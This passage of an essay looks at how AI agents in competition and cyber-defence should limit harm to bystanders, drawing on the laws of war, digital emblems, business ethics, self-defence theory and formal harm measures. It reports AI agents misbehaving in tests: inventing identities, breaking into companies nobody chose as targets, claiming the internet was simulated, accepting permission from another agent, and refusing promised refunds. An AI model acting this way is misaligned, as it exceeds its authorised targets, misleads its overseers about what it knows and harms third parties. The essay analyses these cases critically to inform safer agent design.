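The scenario is hypothetical, but agents already invent identities when it helps them, as one did in the AISI tests. Kwik and Wiese suggest training defence agents with human-supplied examples of identities the agents may not copy, but warn that this is technically difficult. They also recommend signs that an agent cannot easily forge.

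### The digital emblem

The ICRC is developing a sign of this kind. The prototype, the Authentic Digital Emblem, attaches a cryptographically signed claim of protection to a server, a service or a set of data. A hospital could publish a claim backed by a recognised authority, and any program could check the signature. The claim would be harder to fake than a picture of a red cross, because forging the signature would require a signer's secret key.

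D'Cunha and Vignati describe two requirements that ordinary website certificates were not designed to meet. No central body should control the emblem, so that each country's authorities can decide when to display it, as they do with the painted one. An attacker must also be able to check for the emblem without revealing his presence, because otherwise he would probably not check at all.

The emblem does not block an attack, and the ICRC explains that it creates no new legal protection but only makes existing protection visible. A criminal gang could use it to find hospitals that are likely to pay a ransom. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told Swissinfo that people might have had a similar worry in 1864, when the red cross was new, but that visible ambulances turned out to be safer. That history is encouraging for wars between armies that want to obey the law, but it is weaker evidence about ransomware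 gangs because it does not include them.

Automation strengthens the case for the emblem. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals matter more as cyber operations become automated. A human hacker may recognise a hospital from a file name, but an agent working through thousands of machines needs a reliable sign it can check on each one.

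No digital emblem has official recognition yet. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the ICRC began a new phase of the project in July 2026. One aim is to settle who would certify that an organisation is humanitarian. Testing will take several years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on the subject since 2025. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is due to publish a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, in January 2028.

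### Can a machine apply these rules?

Critics of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, doubt that machines can reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They argue that a machine cannot read the cues that distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or a soldier who is surrendering from one who is not. Many lawyers add that proportionality requires a human to judge what harm is excessive.

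Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the critics misread the law. Distinction governs attacks, and the duty falls on the people who carry them out. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a child either, but it is lawful because a soldier decides where to point it. On this view, a weapon that distinguishes poorly between soldiers and civilians is lawful in some places, such as a tank battle in an empty desert, and unlawful in others. Wood also argues that the law requires less judgement of people's intentions than the critics suppose. A soldier who wants to surrender must clearly show it, for example by putting down his weapon and raising his hands, which a machine can learn to recognise.

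Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Critics would say the drone violates distinction, since it aims at cleaners. Wood answers that in both cases the commander is attacking the command centre and expects some civilians to die. Because the drone kills fewer of them, he concludes that the law would forbid the bomb.

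This is a strong argument against a blanket objection to autonomous weapons, but the commander would still have duties after choosing the drone. In the example, the drone recognises uniforms much more reliably than weapons. If its operators could set it to fire only at people in uniform, and nearly all the soldiers inside wore uniforms, the attack would achieve almost as much and the cleaners would probably live. Article 57 and the doubt rule would then both favour that setting.

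Wood's argument also depends on someone knowing roughly what the weapon will do. He accepts this, and says that a less predictable system is lawful in fewer situations. In his view, even weapons that use machine learning carry out processes for their users rather than make decisions. That fits a drone confined to one building better than it fits the agents in the hacking tests. Nobody had chosen the companies that the Claude models broke into, so no commander had verified those targets or weighed the harm. If responsibility stays with people, as Wood argues, they have to answer for the decision to release an agent that might pick such targets.

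The critics and Wood disagree less about proportionality than they seem to. A person can set a limit beforehand on how much harm a particular attack may cause, and a program can estimate the harm and stop if it exceeds that limit. The judgement is still human, but it is only as good as the person's understanding of the situation when she made it. This may not matter over a few minutes, but over a day somebody has to review it.

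The standard for mistakes would be demanding for machines. Article 41 protects an enemy who is out of the fight if an attacker should have recognised this, whatever the attacker believed. By that standard, Claude Mythos 5 could not have excused itself by saying it thought the internet was simulated, because separate copies of the model recognised most of the signs that the internet was real.

### What carries over to ordinary contests

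Proportionality is the rule that carries over worst. It allows a commander to order a strike knowing that it will kill civilians, provided the deaths are not excessive relative to the expected military advantage. This holds for both sides, whichever started the war. A larger market share does not justify such harm, so a delivery company may not plan to run over one pedestrian a year to beat a rival, however much money it saves.

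The rule is also too narrow for peacetime, because it leaves out most of the ways software harms bystanders. High petrol prices and cancelled visa appointments involve no death, injury or damage to an object, so a pricing agent could overcharge every customer and still comply with the laws of war.

The doubt rule carries over well to software, where it is less risky to follow. A soldier who waits to be sure may be shot, while an agent that waits usually loses a few minutes or a sale. The rule also suits network defence, where most of the connections that a good detector flags can be innocent. But the presumption should be broader online than in Article 52, which covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An agent should presume that any machine it has no permission to touch belongs to a third party. It can still protect itself by briefly blocking a suspicious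 connection.

Most of the precautions carry over too. If two plans work about equally well, an agent can compare the harm from each without putting a value on winning. The firm that helped set off the flash crash could have sold its contracts over several hours, as it had done before. But Schmitt reads the duty of precaution as applying only where the attacker gives up no military advantage. If competitors borrowed that version, it would forbid only pointless harm. The firm could have replied that selling slowly left it exposed to a falling market for longer, so a peacetime version would have to require giving up some advantage.

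Article 51 has another rule worth borrowing, that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. If an attacker hides inside a hospital's network, the defender still has duties to the patients. Likewise, a seller's agent could not justify cheating customers by pointing out that its rival does it.

Protected markers could also be useful outside war. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* charter notes that emblems can rest on other laws, agreements or standards, so a blood bank or an emergency call centre might display one in peacetime. There is some evidence that agents would heed them: in Anthropic's replays of one incident, a notice forbidding access made further contact with the company much rarer. Agents would also have to learn that the lack of a marker does not make a system a legitimate target. Under Article 56 of the Protocol, dams and nuclear power stations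 keep their protection even if nobody has marked them.

A commander's personal responsibility is the hardest part of the laws of war to reproduce in software. An officer who orders an unlawful attack can face trial, and although such trials are rare, the possibility gives officers a reason to ask questions first. Courts cannot imprison an agent. Its user may be a diner who doesn't know how it books tables, and its developer may never learn what it did. For an agent that could do serious harm, the organisation that deploys it could name a person who sets its limits, can stop it and has to answer for the result. Agents would also have to take permission only from people with that authority. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent took permission from another agent.

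## What do competitors owe outsiders in peacetime?

A man who opens a bakery across the street from an existing one might put its owner out of business. If he caused her the same loss by smashing her oven, he would have to pay for it and could be prosecuted. He owes her nothing for taking her customers, even though he did it on purpose and knew what she would lose. An explanation of why he may do this should also show how far the permission extends, and whether it covers harm to people who aren't his competitors.

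In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill noted that whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought people in general are better off if this doesn't deter anyone from trying, so the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of harm. He thought society should interfere only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

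Mill was writing about "disappointed competitors", and his short list of forbidden methods protects outsiders less well. The dining assistants that reserve every table in town use no force and arguably no fraud. The same is true of a price-monitoring agent that slows down a server for everyone else. Mill did mention a safeguard for buyers, the freedom to go to another seller, but it fails when sellers keep prices high together or when an agent has taken all the tables.

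### Does a role give permission?

The philosopher Arthur Applbaum doubts that taking part in a contest changes what a person may do to others. Lawyers, campaign strategists and executives often claim that their role permits acts that would otherwise be wrong. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) replies that institutions ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions". He thinks the usual defences confuse expecting an act with consenting to it, and what the rules allow with what is fair. Someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to hide its defects without consenting to it. The rules of politics may allow a candidate to smear his opponent, but that doesn't make it fair to her or to the voters.

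Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland everyone pursues his own advantage, and one man dumps toxic waste near another's backyard. The people of Roland have the same selfish aims, but each hands them to a trustee who pursues them as a professional duty. One trustee lobbies for a law that would let her client dispose of his poisons quickly, despite the risk to a third person's health, and she believes it would be wrong to refuse. The harm is the same in both countries, but the people of Roland are proud of their virtue. Applbaum asks how anyone can have a duty to do for a client what would be wrong to do for herself. A promise to the client can't create such a duty, since a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force.

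An AI agent is in much the same position as a trustee in Roland, because it pursues someone else's aims on instruction. If Applbaum is right, telling an agent to win doesn't permit it to do anything its principal wasn't already permitted to do.

He finds the fair play defence most promising. It holds that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens, which might include some rough treatment by other players. This could cover the first baker, who also relied on the freedom to open a shop and attract customers. It doesn't fit the family that phones for a table at six very well, because the family gains nothing from the diners' race to reserve.

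Applbaum judges a harm by whether the person harmed could reasonably accept the reasons for it, and he doubts that a benefit to other people will usually satisfy her. He acknowledges that a utilitarian, who adds up benefits and burdens across everyone, would have no deep objection to a practice in which the two balance. His challenge therefore has less force for utilitarian readers.

### Heath's answer

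In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath is more specific about what competition permits. He observes that much of ordinary morality stops people from acting in ways that leave everyone worse off, as subway riders do when they all leave their newspapers on the seats. Competition deliberately creates a similar situation. If one runner trains for four hours a day, her rivals have to do the same, and the most talented runner still wins. The runners would be better off if they all trained less, but spectators get a better race.

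In a market, sellers who undercut each other earn less, but buyers pay less, and everyone else can learn from the resulting prices how scarce things are. These benefits to outsiders justify the losses that competitors impose on one another, so a tactic that destroys the benefits isn't justified. A figure skater may try to beat her rival by practising harder, but not by having someone attack the rival's knee, as an associate of Tonya Harding did in 1994.

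On Heath's view, firms may compete by cutting prices, changing how much they sell, and improving their products or methods, but they must not profit from market failures, conditions that stop a market from using resources efficiently. The main ones are externalities, market power (the ability to keep prices above the competitive level) and information asymmetries, where one side knows something important that the other doesn't. In Hungary in 1994, some paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it lead-based, to improve the spice's colour. Buyers couldn't tell, so honest makers came under pressure to do the same. An epidemic of lead poisoning followed, and officials had to remove all paprika from the country's shops.

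Heath partly agrees with Applbaum. He accepts that competitors do each other real harm, and says that competition gives them only "a set of highly specific exemptions" from ordinary morality. He also admits that justifying this harm by its benefits to other people is awkward, since it treats the competitors partly as instruments.

His position has definite implications for three kinds of harm to outsiders.

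Sellers in a price cartel are considerate to each other, and that is what makes the cartel wrong. Competition pushes sellers to cut prices, which is justified because buyers benefit, and the cartel relieves the sellers of that pressure by taking the benefit away. Heath adds that high prices mislead other businesses, which see a shortage that doesn't exist and move resources to meet it. His reasoning also seems to condemn pricing programs that learn, without any agreement, to punish every price cut, a practice antitrust law mostly doesn't cover. He considers the law imprecise and expects firms to respect its purpose even where its wording doesn't apply.

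Suppose two shops sell the same $50 kettle with a promise to refund faulty ones, and 4 per cent are faulty. Refunds cost an honest shop an average of $2 per kettle sold. A shop that refuses to pay them, as AI agents running simulated shops sometimes have, can charge $49 and still make $1 more per kettle than its honest rival. It wins customers because they can't tell in advance that it will break its promise, which is the kind of information asymmetry the paprika makers exploited. Refusing a customer who changed her mind after the return deadline is different, because she got what she paid for.

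A company may watch a competitor's prices, since this helps it compete. But suppose its agent sends a server so many queries that 5,000 other users each lose a minute a day. If their time is worth $15 an hour, together they lose $1,250 a day. If checking less often would cost the company $200 a day, it saves less than the other users lose. Heath would count this as moving a cost to other people rather than reducing it. The company should pay for more capacity or have its agent send fewer queries.

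### Objections to Heath

Competition can do terrible harm without any market failure. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves. Nobody lied, polluted or fixed a price, so Heath's rules don't forbid anything that happened. Heath's two replies are that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to its losers, and that a government could redistribute wealth without giving up an efficient market.

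Endörfer and Larue answer that Ann's ruin in their example produces no efficiency gain that could outweigh it, and that Bob might lose more in tax than he ever gained from the market. This is a good objection to treating efficiency as all that matters morally, but a weaker argument that Bob should stop selling blue apples, since he can't see Ann's savings and society can feed her more reliably than he can. An agent that knows its purchases will leave a town without medicine doesn't have that excuse. Endörfer and Larue also point out that a large purchase can raise the price for later buyers, who had no part in the sale.

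Heath's rules may also require information that nobody has. The efficient amount of pollution is usually above zero, and a factory can't find it without knowing how much its neighbours mind the smoke and what they would pay for cheaper goods. Heath replies that his rules are guidelines, and that managers are usually in a good position to tell whether they have reduced a cost or shifted it to someone else. That seems right in easy cases. The company with the price-monitoring agent can see that the server slows down whenever its agent is running, even if it can't calculate the ideal number of queries.

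A harder problem comes from an argument that Heath himself uses against those who think free markets make morality unnecessary. He points out that once a market is imperfect in one way, removing another imperfection may make things worse. For example, a polluting monopolist charges too much and therefore produces less, which also reduces its pollution, so breaking up the monopoly could increase pollution. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that Heath's approach doesn't apply to real markets. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, argues more moderately that the rules leave managers far more discretion than they appear to. With AI agents, much of that discretion would pass to the developer, who would exercise it for every firm that used the model.

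Firms that follow the rules may also lose to firms that don't. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from obeying all of his rules in the near term. In his view, this pressure can excuse a violation but not justify it. The manager may be less to blame, but the firm has still wronged the customer.

Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that competitive acts can be compatible with ordinary moral norms and that competition doesn't need a morality of its own. This view may differ little from Heath's in practice, because Heath's exemptions are narrow. But ordinary morality explains the refund case better. The customer has a complaint because the shop broke its promise to her, whether or not that made the market less efficient.

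### Endangering a bystander in self-defence

A hospital defending its network has a better reason to act than a shop seeking more customers. Philosophers have worked out how far self-defence can justify harm to others, mostly from cases where someone's life is at stake.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) begins with a villain who is trying to kill someone. The victim may kill him. Thomson thinks the victim may also kill an attacker who is not responsible for his actions, or a person who is falling through no fault of her own and will crush the victim. In her view, each of them will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed, so none of them has a right not to be killed in his defence. A bystander keeps her rights because she isn't about to violate anyone else's. The victim may not redirect the danger on to her, use her as a shield, or knock her off a narrow bridge to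 get away.

Thomson's critics mostly accept this protection for bystanders, but some think it should cover more people. Michael Otsuka argues that an innocent person who poses a threat is morally equivalent to a bystander, so killing her in self-defence is wrong too. *Refuting Otsuka's MET* (Smith, 2023) sets out Otsuka's argument step by step and argues against the equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable to defensive harm. Many philosophers find this too restrictive, because it would rule out killing either the falling person or a careful driver who has lost control of her car.

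The dentist whose hijacked PC is attacking a hospital resembles the falling person, because her property poses the threat but she has done nothing wrong. Thomson and Otsuka's disagreement matters if blocking her traffic isn't enough and the only effective defence would destroy her disk. Thomson's reasoning suggests that the dentist's innocence doesn't protect the machine, while Otsuka's suggests treating it almost like any other stranger's computer. Her patients, whose records are on the disk, are bystanders on either view.

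### Means and side effects

A traditional principle called the *doctrine of double effect* forbids harming someone as a means to a good end, but sometimes allows the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, only the second raid can be permissible, and only if the factory is important enough.

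Thomson thinks this puts too much weight on what the pilot has in mind. If he asks whether he may drop his bombs, it would be odd to answer that it depends on his intentions. Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, also criticises the ban on intending harm and describes cases in which she thinks even terror bombing would be permissible.

For software, a better test is whether the plan would still succeed if the bystander were absent. An agent's intentions are hard to establish, but what its plan requires can often be checked.

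Harm to outsiders still needs a justification when it is only a side effect of competing. Thomson thinks a man may not knock a bystander off a bridge while escaping, even though he would have escaped just as easily if she hadn't been there. Applbaum also rejects the defence that a competitor's harmful acts are only by-products of a good system, because people, not the system, commit the violations.

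### Paying for justified harm

The man on the bridge could surely knock over a stranger's bicycle to save his life, but he should probably pay for the damage. American courts reached a similar conclusion about property in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* In November 1905 a violent storm made it unsafe for a steamship to leave a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through or broke. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock.

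In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but ordered the shipowner to pay for the damage, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. The court said the shipowner would not have been liable if the storm had simply thrown the ship against the dock. A dissenting judge thought the dock owner had accepted the risk by doing business with ships.

Making shipowners pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to take it into account. A shipowner that would cause $500 in damage by staying at a dock will stay and pay if leaving would put $5,000 at risk. If leaving would risk only $300, it will leave. A shipowner that didn't have to pay would stay in both cases.

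A company that is losing a price war can't claim this privilege, because losing customers is not an emergency. Offering compensation also doesn't make it permissible to kill a bystander. The rule is also hard to apply to many small losses. A hospital that blocks a shared internet address to stop an attack may take a bakery's website offline for six hours. By the reasoning in *Vincent*, the hospital should pay for the lost orders, but courts are often reluctant to award lost income without property damage. Even a hospital willing to pay may never learn that it affected the bakery. An agent could at least record what it blocked and for how long, so that people who lost money could find out why.

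### Retaliating only against the wrongdoer

States sometimes respond to another state's violation of international law with a *countermeasure*, an act that would otherwise be illegal itself. For example, a state might stop honouring a treaty with a government that has hacked its ministries. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules. A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible, and only to make it comply with the law again. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force.

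Limits on who may be targeted in retaliation date back to at least 1930, when arbitrators ruled on Germany's sinking of the *Cysne*, a steamer from neutral Portugal. Germany had sunk the ship in 1915 under contraband rules that it had tightened in retaliation against Britain. The arbitrators decided that Germany could not apply its retaliation to Portugal, which had done nothing to provoke it.

The rule protects outsiders' legal rights but not all of their interests. The Commission accepted that if one state suspends a trade agreement with another, companies elsewhere may lose business or even go bankrupt. Those companies have no complaint under this rule unless the measure violates their own rights. A state that blames the wrong country acts at its own risk and may have to answer for the mistake even if the evidence looked convincing.

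This makes automated online retaliation legally dangerous. Suppose one country attacks another's power company through hijacked servers in a third. A program that strikes back at the address it sees will hit the third country, much as Germany's retaliation hit Portugal. To act lawfully, the program would have to establish that a state was behind the attack, which state it was, and that the attack broke international law. An Australian Army research paper, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, concludes that automatic "hack-backs" would require complex legal and factual assessments of this kind, and that errors could escalate a conflict.

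Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, is more sympathetic to fast responses. He argues that overly strict limits reward whoever attacks first, so the victim should have some leeway in judging what response is proportionate. In return, the victim should take precautions such as mapping an adversary's network in advance, having a second system monitor its agent, and regularly reviewing the agent's performance. It should also help repair damage where feasible, including damage to third countries, for instance by supplying a software patch. He acknowledges that part of this describes what the law should become.

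A duty to repair resembles the rule in *Vincent*, and a patch can reach thousands of victims who would never receive a payment. But repairing the damage afterwards doesn't make it lawful to retaliate against the wrong country. International law has a separate and much narrower plea of necessity for a state that has to infringe an innocent state's rights. The act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously impair the other state's essential interests. The International Law Commission left open whether the state must then pay compensation.

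Companies have no right to take countermeasures, but the limit on targets makes sense for them too. A seller's agent may report a rival's fake reviews but may not post fake ones itself. Heath reaches the same conclusion by comparing business to sport, where a good player doesn't cheat just because her opponent does.

### Shared norms and remaining disagreements

These sources broadly agree that neither the wish to win nor a rival's misconduct is enough to justify harming an outsider. Most would also condemn a plan that works only because an outsider loses, although Kamm allows exceptions in extreme cases. These norms rule out, for example, hijacking a stranger's computer or breaking a promise to a customer in order to finance a lower price.

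Mill and Heath would allow losses that reach people through prices, as would the Commission in most cases. Endörfer and Larue would count the severe ones, and propose that market participants should at least not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. It seems reasonable for an agent to ignore ordinary price changes, but not those that would foreseeably leave people without food, medicine or shelter.

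It is also unclear when payment is enough. *Vincent* allows someone in an emergency to damage property and pay afterwards, but Thomson would not let them kill a bystander at any price. Many harms from software, such as a cancelled operation or exposed medical records, lie between these cases. Money can't fully make up for either, so an agent should not treat the expected compensation as a full measure of the harm.

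The blame-based view of self-defence and the law of countermeasures differ most on honest mistakes. The first is lenient toward someone who acted reasonably on bad evidence, while the second holds a state responsible for blaming the wrong country. The stricter rule suits automated agents better, at least for deciding who pays, because the organisation that deployed the agent, not the outsider, chose to rely on its judgement.

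## How can the duty be written as a decision rule?

A programmer who wants an agent to spare bystanders must turn words like "excessive" and "doubt" into something the agent can calculate or look up. The options are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose 10,000 hijacked home devices, mostly routers and cameras, flood an online concert ticket shop's network with traffic on the morning of a big sale. Similar devices, infected with a program called Mirai, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours in October 2016. If the shop's defence agent does nothing, the shop loses $100,000 in sales. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent may pick only one response. The figures in this example are invented.

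Filtering traffic at the shop's own border saves only $40,000, because much of the flood still clogs the line into the shop. The filter also turns away 500 genuine customers, each of whom loses time worth $2.

The agent could instead ask internet providers to block the devices. The providers would do this by cutting off the 10,000 homes for two hours, which would save $80,000. Most households would hardly notice, but 1,000 would lose about $10 each, for example because somebody misses a work call.

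Or the agent could break into the devices through the weakness the attacker used and disable them. BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, did this to insecure home devices, and its anonymous creator claimed to have disabled more than ten million. This option saves $95,000, but about 200 devices never work again, at a cost of $100 each. There is also a 1 per cent chance that one of them connects somebody's medical alarm and that person dies, which the example counts as a loss of $5 million.

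| Response | Expected gain to the shop, *G* | Expected harm to bystanders, *H* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Filter at the border | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| Ask providers to block | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Disable the devices | $95,000 | $70,000 |

Like the dentist with the hijacked PC, the households are bystanders even though their devices are attacking the shop.

### A price, a limit or a ban

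A weighted rule puts a price on harm. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$G(a) - \lambda H(a)$$

where *λ* is how many dollars of its own gain the shop will give up to spare bystanders one dollar of harm. With *λ* at 1, filtering scores $39,000, asking the providers $70,000 and disabling the devices $25,000, so the agent asks the providers.

A constrained rule sets a limit *c* on expected harm, and the agent gains as much as it can within the limit:

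$$\max_a\, G(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(a) \le c$$

With a limit of $20,000, the agent again asks the providers. The two rules differ in the way that taxing pollution differs from capping it.

With a list of forbidden acts, *F*, the agent strikes out everything on the list before it weighs anything:

$$\max_{a \notin F}\, G(a)$$

If the list includes altering a device without its owner's permission, the agent can't disable the devices, and it asks the providers.

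The weighted and constrained rules depend heavily on their settings.

| Response chosen | Weighted rule, if *λ* is | Constrained rule, if *c* is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the devices | below 0.25 | $70,000 or more |
| Ask providers to block | 0.25 to about 4.4 | $10,000 to $70,000 |
| Filter at the border | about 4.4 to 40 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Do nothing | above 40 | below $1,000 |

The weighted rule gives the wrong answer for a bigger shop. Suppose the gains are five times as large and *λ* is still 1. Disabling the devices would then score $475,000 − $70,000 = $405,000, and asking the providers would score $390,000. The agent would break into 10,000 strangers' devices and risk somebody's life, although the only change is that the households' devices are attacking a larger company. Protecting ticket sales is a poor reason to make this trade, even though the laws of war accept a similar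 one for a military advantage.

The weighted rule also relies on numbers that nobody knows. An agent in the middle of an attack cannot tell whether the chance of a death is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, yet the rule's result depends on which it is. At 0.1 per cent, the expected harm from disabling the devices falls to $25,000, and disabling them ties with asking the providers, even for the original shop.

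The constrained rule gives no weight to harm below the limit. Suppose the providers offer a longer block that saves the shop an extra $100 and costs the households an extra $9,000. The total harm is $19,000, within the $20,000 limit, so the agent takes the offer. A limit can also be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, no matter how much someone wants one, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

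A ban gives the wrong result when the forbidden act would do the least harm. Mirai sits only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removes it, at least until the attacker returns. A restart would take each household offline for a minute, but it alters the device without permission, so the agent asks for a two-hour block instead. This mistake seems more acceptable than the other two because the agent can't be sure that every device will come back after a restart, and because someone with proper authority can grant an exception, as a court did when it allowed the FBI to clean hundreds of infected servers.

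Combining the rules lets each one cover cases the others miss. Suppose the shop's agent may never alter other people's devices, may cause at most $20,000 of expected harm, and weighs any harm below that at twice its own gain. The ban protects the households from the bigger shop. With harm weighted double, the longer block scores $80,100 − $38,000 = $42,100 against $60,000 for the two-hour one, so the agent rejects it.

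Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an early design of this mixed kind in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" for armed military robots sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon. It checked each proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the robot's orders. If the proposal passed, the governor estimated the civilian harm and searched for a combination of weapon and aim that kept it within a limit set by the target's importance. If it found no such combination, the robot did not fire. A governor like this can check only what the rest of the system reports, so if Claude Mythos 5 had reported that the internet was simulated, the governor would have found no outsiders to protect.

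### How sure must the agent be?

An agent often doesn't know whether its target is an opponent at all. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Striking a true opponent gains *B*, striking a bystander costs *L*, and holding back gains and costs nothing. Striking is then worthwhile on average only if

$$pB - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If *L* is 20 times *B*, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The designer still has to decide how much a stranger's loss matters, because *L* must include any extra weight given to bystanders. Using the formula requires the designer to state a figure, which the doubt rule in the laws of war does not require.

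Suppose the shop's agent finds a server that seems to be sending orders to the hijacked devices. The agent is 90 per cent sure that the attacker rents the server. If not, the server belongs to a bakery and the attacker has hijacked it too. If the harm of wiping the bakery's server would be 20 times the benefit of wiping the attacker's, the agent must leave the server alone.

A brief block on a suspicious address needs much less certainty. In the example, filtering gains the shop $4 for each of the 10,000 attacking addresses, and turning away a genuine customer costs her $2. The threshold is 2/(2 + 4), so a one-in-three chance that the address is attacking is enough to block it.

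The agent also needs an accurate estimate of *p*, which is easy to get wrong. Because most traffic is innocent, even a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks can be wrong about ten times in eleven when it flags a connection. If an agent mistook the 99 per cent for *p*, most of its strikes would hit bystanders. At those odds, acting is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good.

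The threshold rises when the agent has a gentler option. Suppose *B* is 1, *L* is 20, and the agent can block the suspicious server's traffic instead of wiping it. Blocking brings a benefit of 0.8 if the server is the attacker's and does 0.1 of harm if it is the bakery's. Compared with blocking, wiping adds a benefit of only 0.2 in the first case and a loss of 19.9 in the second. The agent should therefore wipe the server only if *p* is above 19.9/20.1, or about 99 per cent. An agent that compares striking only with doing nothing will strike too readily.

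### Harm compared with what?

The figures for *H* compare each response with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. If a person ends up with outcome *y*, the harm to her is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid \text{what happened})\, \max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

Here *y\** is an outcome that a default action might have produced instead, and *U* measures how well off she is. The agent uses what actually happened to estimate how likely each *y\** was. It then follows a weighted rule, maximising *U* − *λh*. In their version the agent serves the same person it might harm, but the measure also works for a bystander.

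Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, so an agent that only counts survivors can't choose between them. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

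Because of the maximum in the formula, one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Suppose the providers' block also fixes slow connections in the other 9,000 homes, which is worth $2 to each. The households are $8,000 better off as a group, but the harm to the 1,000 harmed households is still $10,000.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can't reliably avoid needless harm if its objective depends only on outcomes and actions, at least when outcomes matter enough to affect which action is best. Whatever penalties the designer chooses, conditions can change so that the agent picks a more harmful action for no benefit. For example, a penalty for every offline home counts homes disconnected by a storm as well as those disconnected by the agent. The agent needs a model of what caused each outage to tell them apart.

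Avoiding harm can require little sacrifice. In a model of how patients respond to an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. A small sacrifice may matter more in a contest, where a slight disadvantage can decide who wins.

#### Choosing the default

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using "no treatment" as the default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They compare a person's outcome with a default level of well-being, based on what she could reasonably expect, and with what other available actions would have achieved. By their count, the riskier treatment harms 20 per cent of patients and the milder one harms the 16 per cent who die of the disease but would have survived with the riskier treatment.

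This objection is weaker than it looks because Richens and colleagues let the default vary. When clinical guidelines require a treatment, for example, the researchers compare a doctor who withholds it with one who gives it. They also argue that the rival definition wrongly classifies merely failing to help as harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer can't save him, but under the rival definition the officer has harmed him.

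Both groups leave the choice of default to people, and that choice matters a lot for bystanders. If the households' default is a connection free of malware, the ticket shop may count as harming them whenever it could have cleaned their devices and didn't, which is too much to ask of a stranger. Being left alone is a more reasonable default for the households, while a customer who has already paid for a ticket can expect to receive it.

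Comparing harm with what would have happened anyway also lets the agent excuse damage that someone else was about to do. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a nearby rebel camp and bombs it. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so by a simple comparison the drone did no harm. Beckers and colleagues conclude that it did harm the refugees, because its bombs killed them. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict about the first of two thieves, by leaving out that thief's effect on what the second one does. Likewise, the ticket shop's agent should not be able to excuse wrecking a router by predicting that another company's agent would have wrecked it ten minutes later.

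The list of alternatives also matters. In another example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Bob is injured when his self-driving car hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it saved him from something worse. But Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him, and if he is right, the car caused him an avoidable injury. In the flood example, an agent whose only options were to disable the devices or do nothing would disable them even with *λ* at 1, since $25,000 is better than zero. The relevant harm there came from the designer's failure to include the providers among the agent's options.

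#### Adding up the harm

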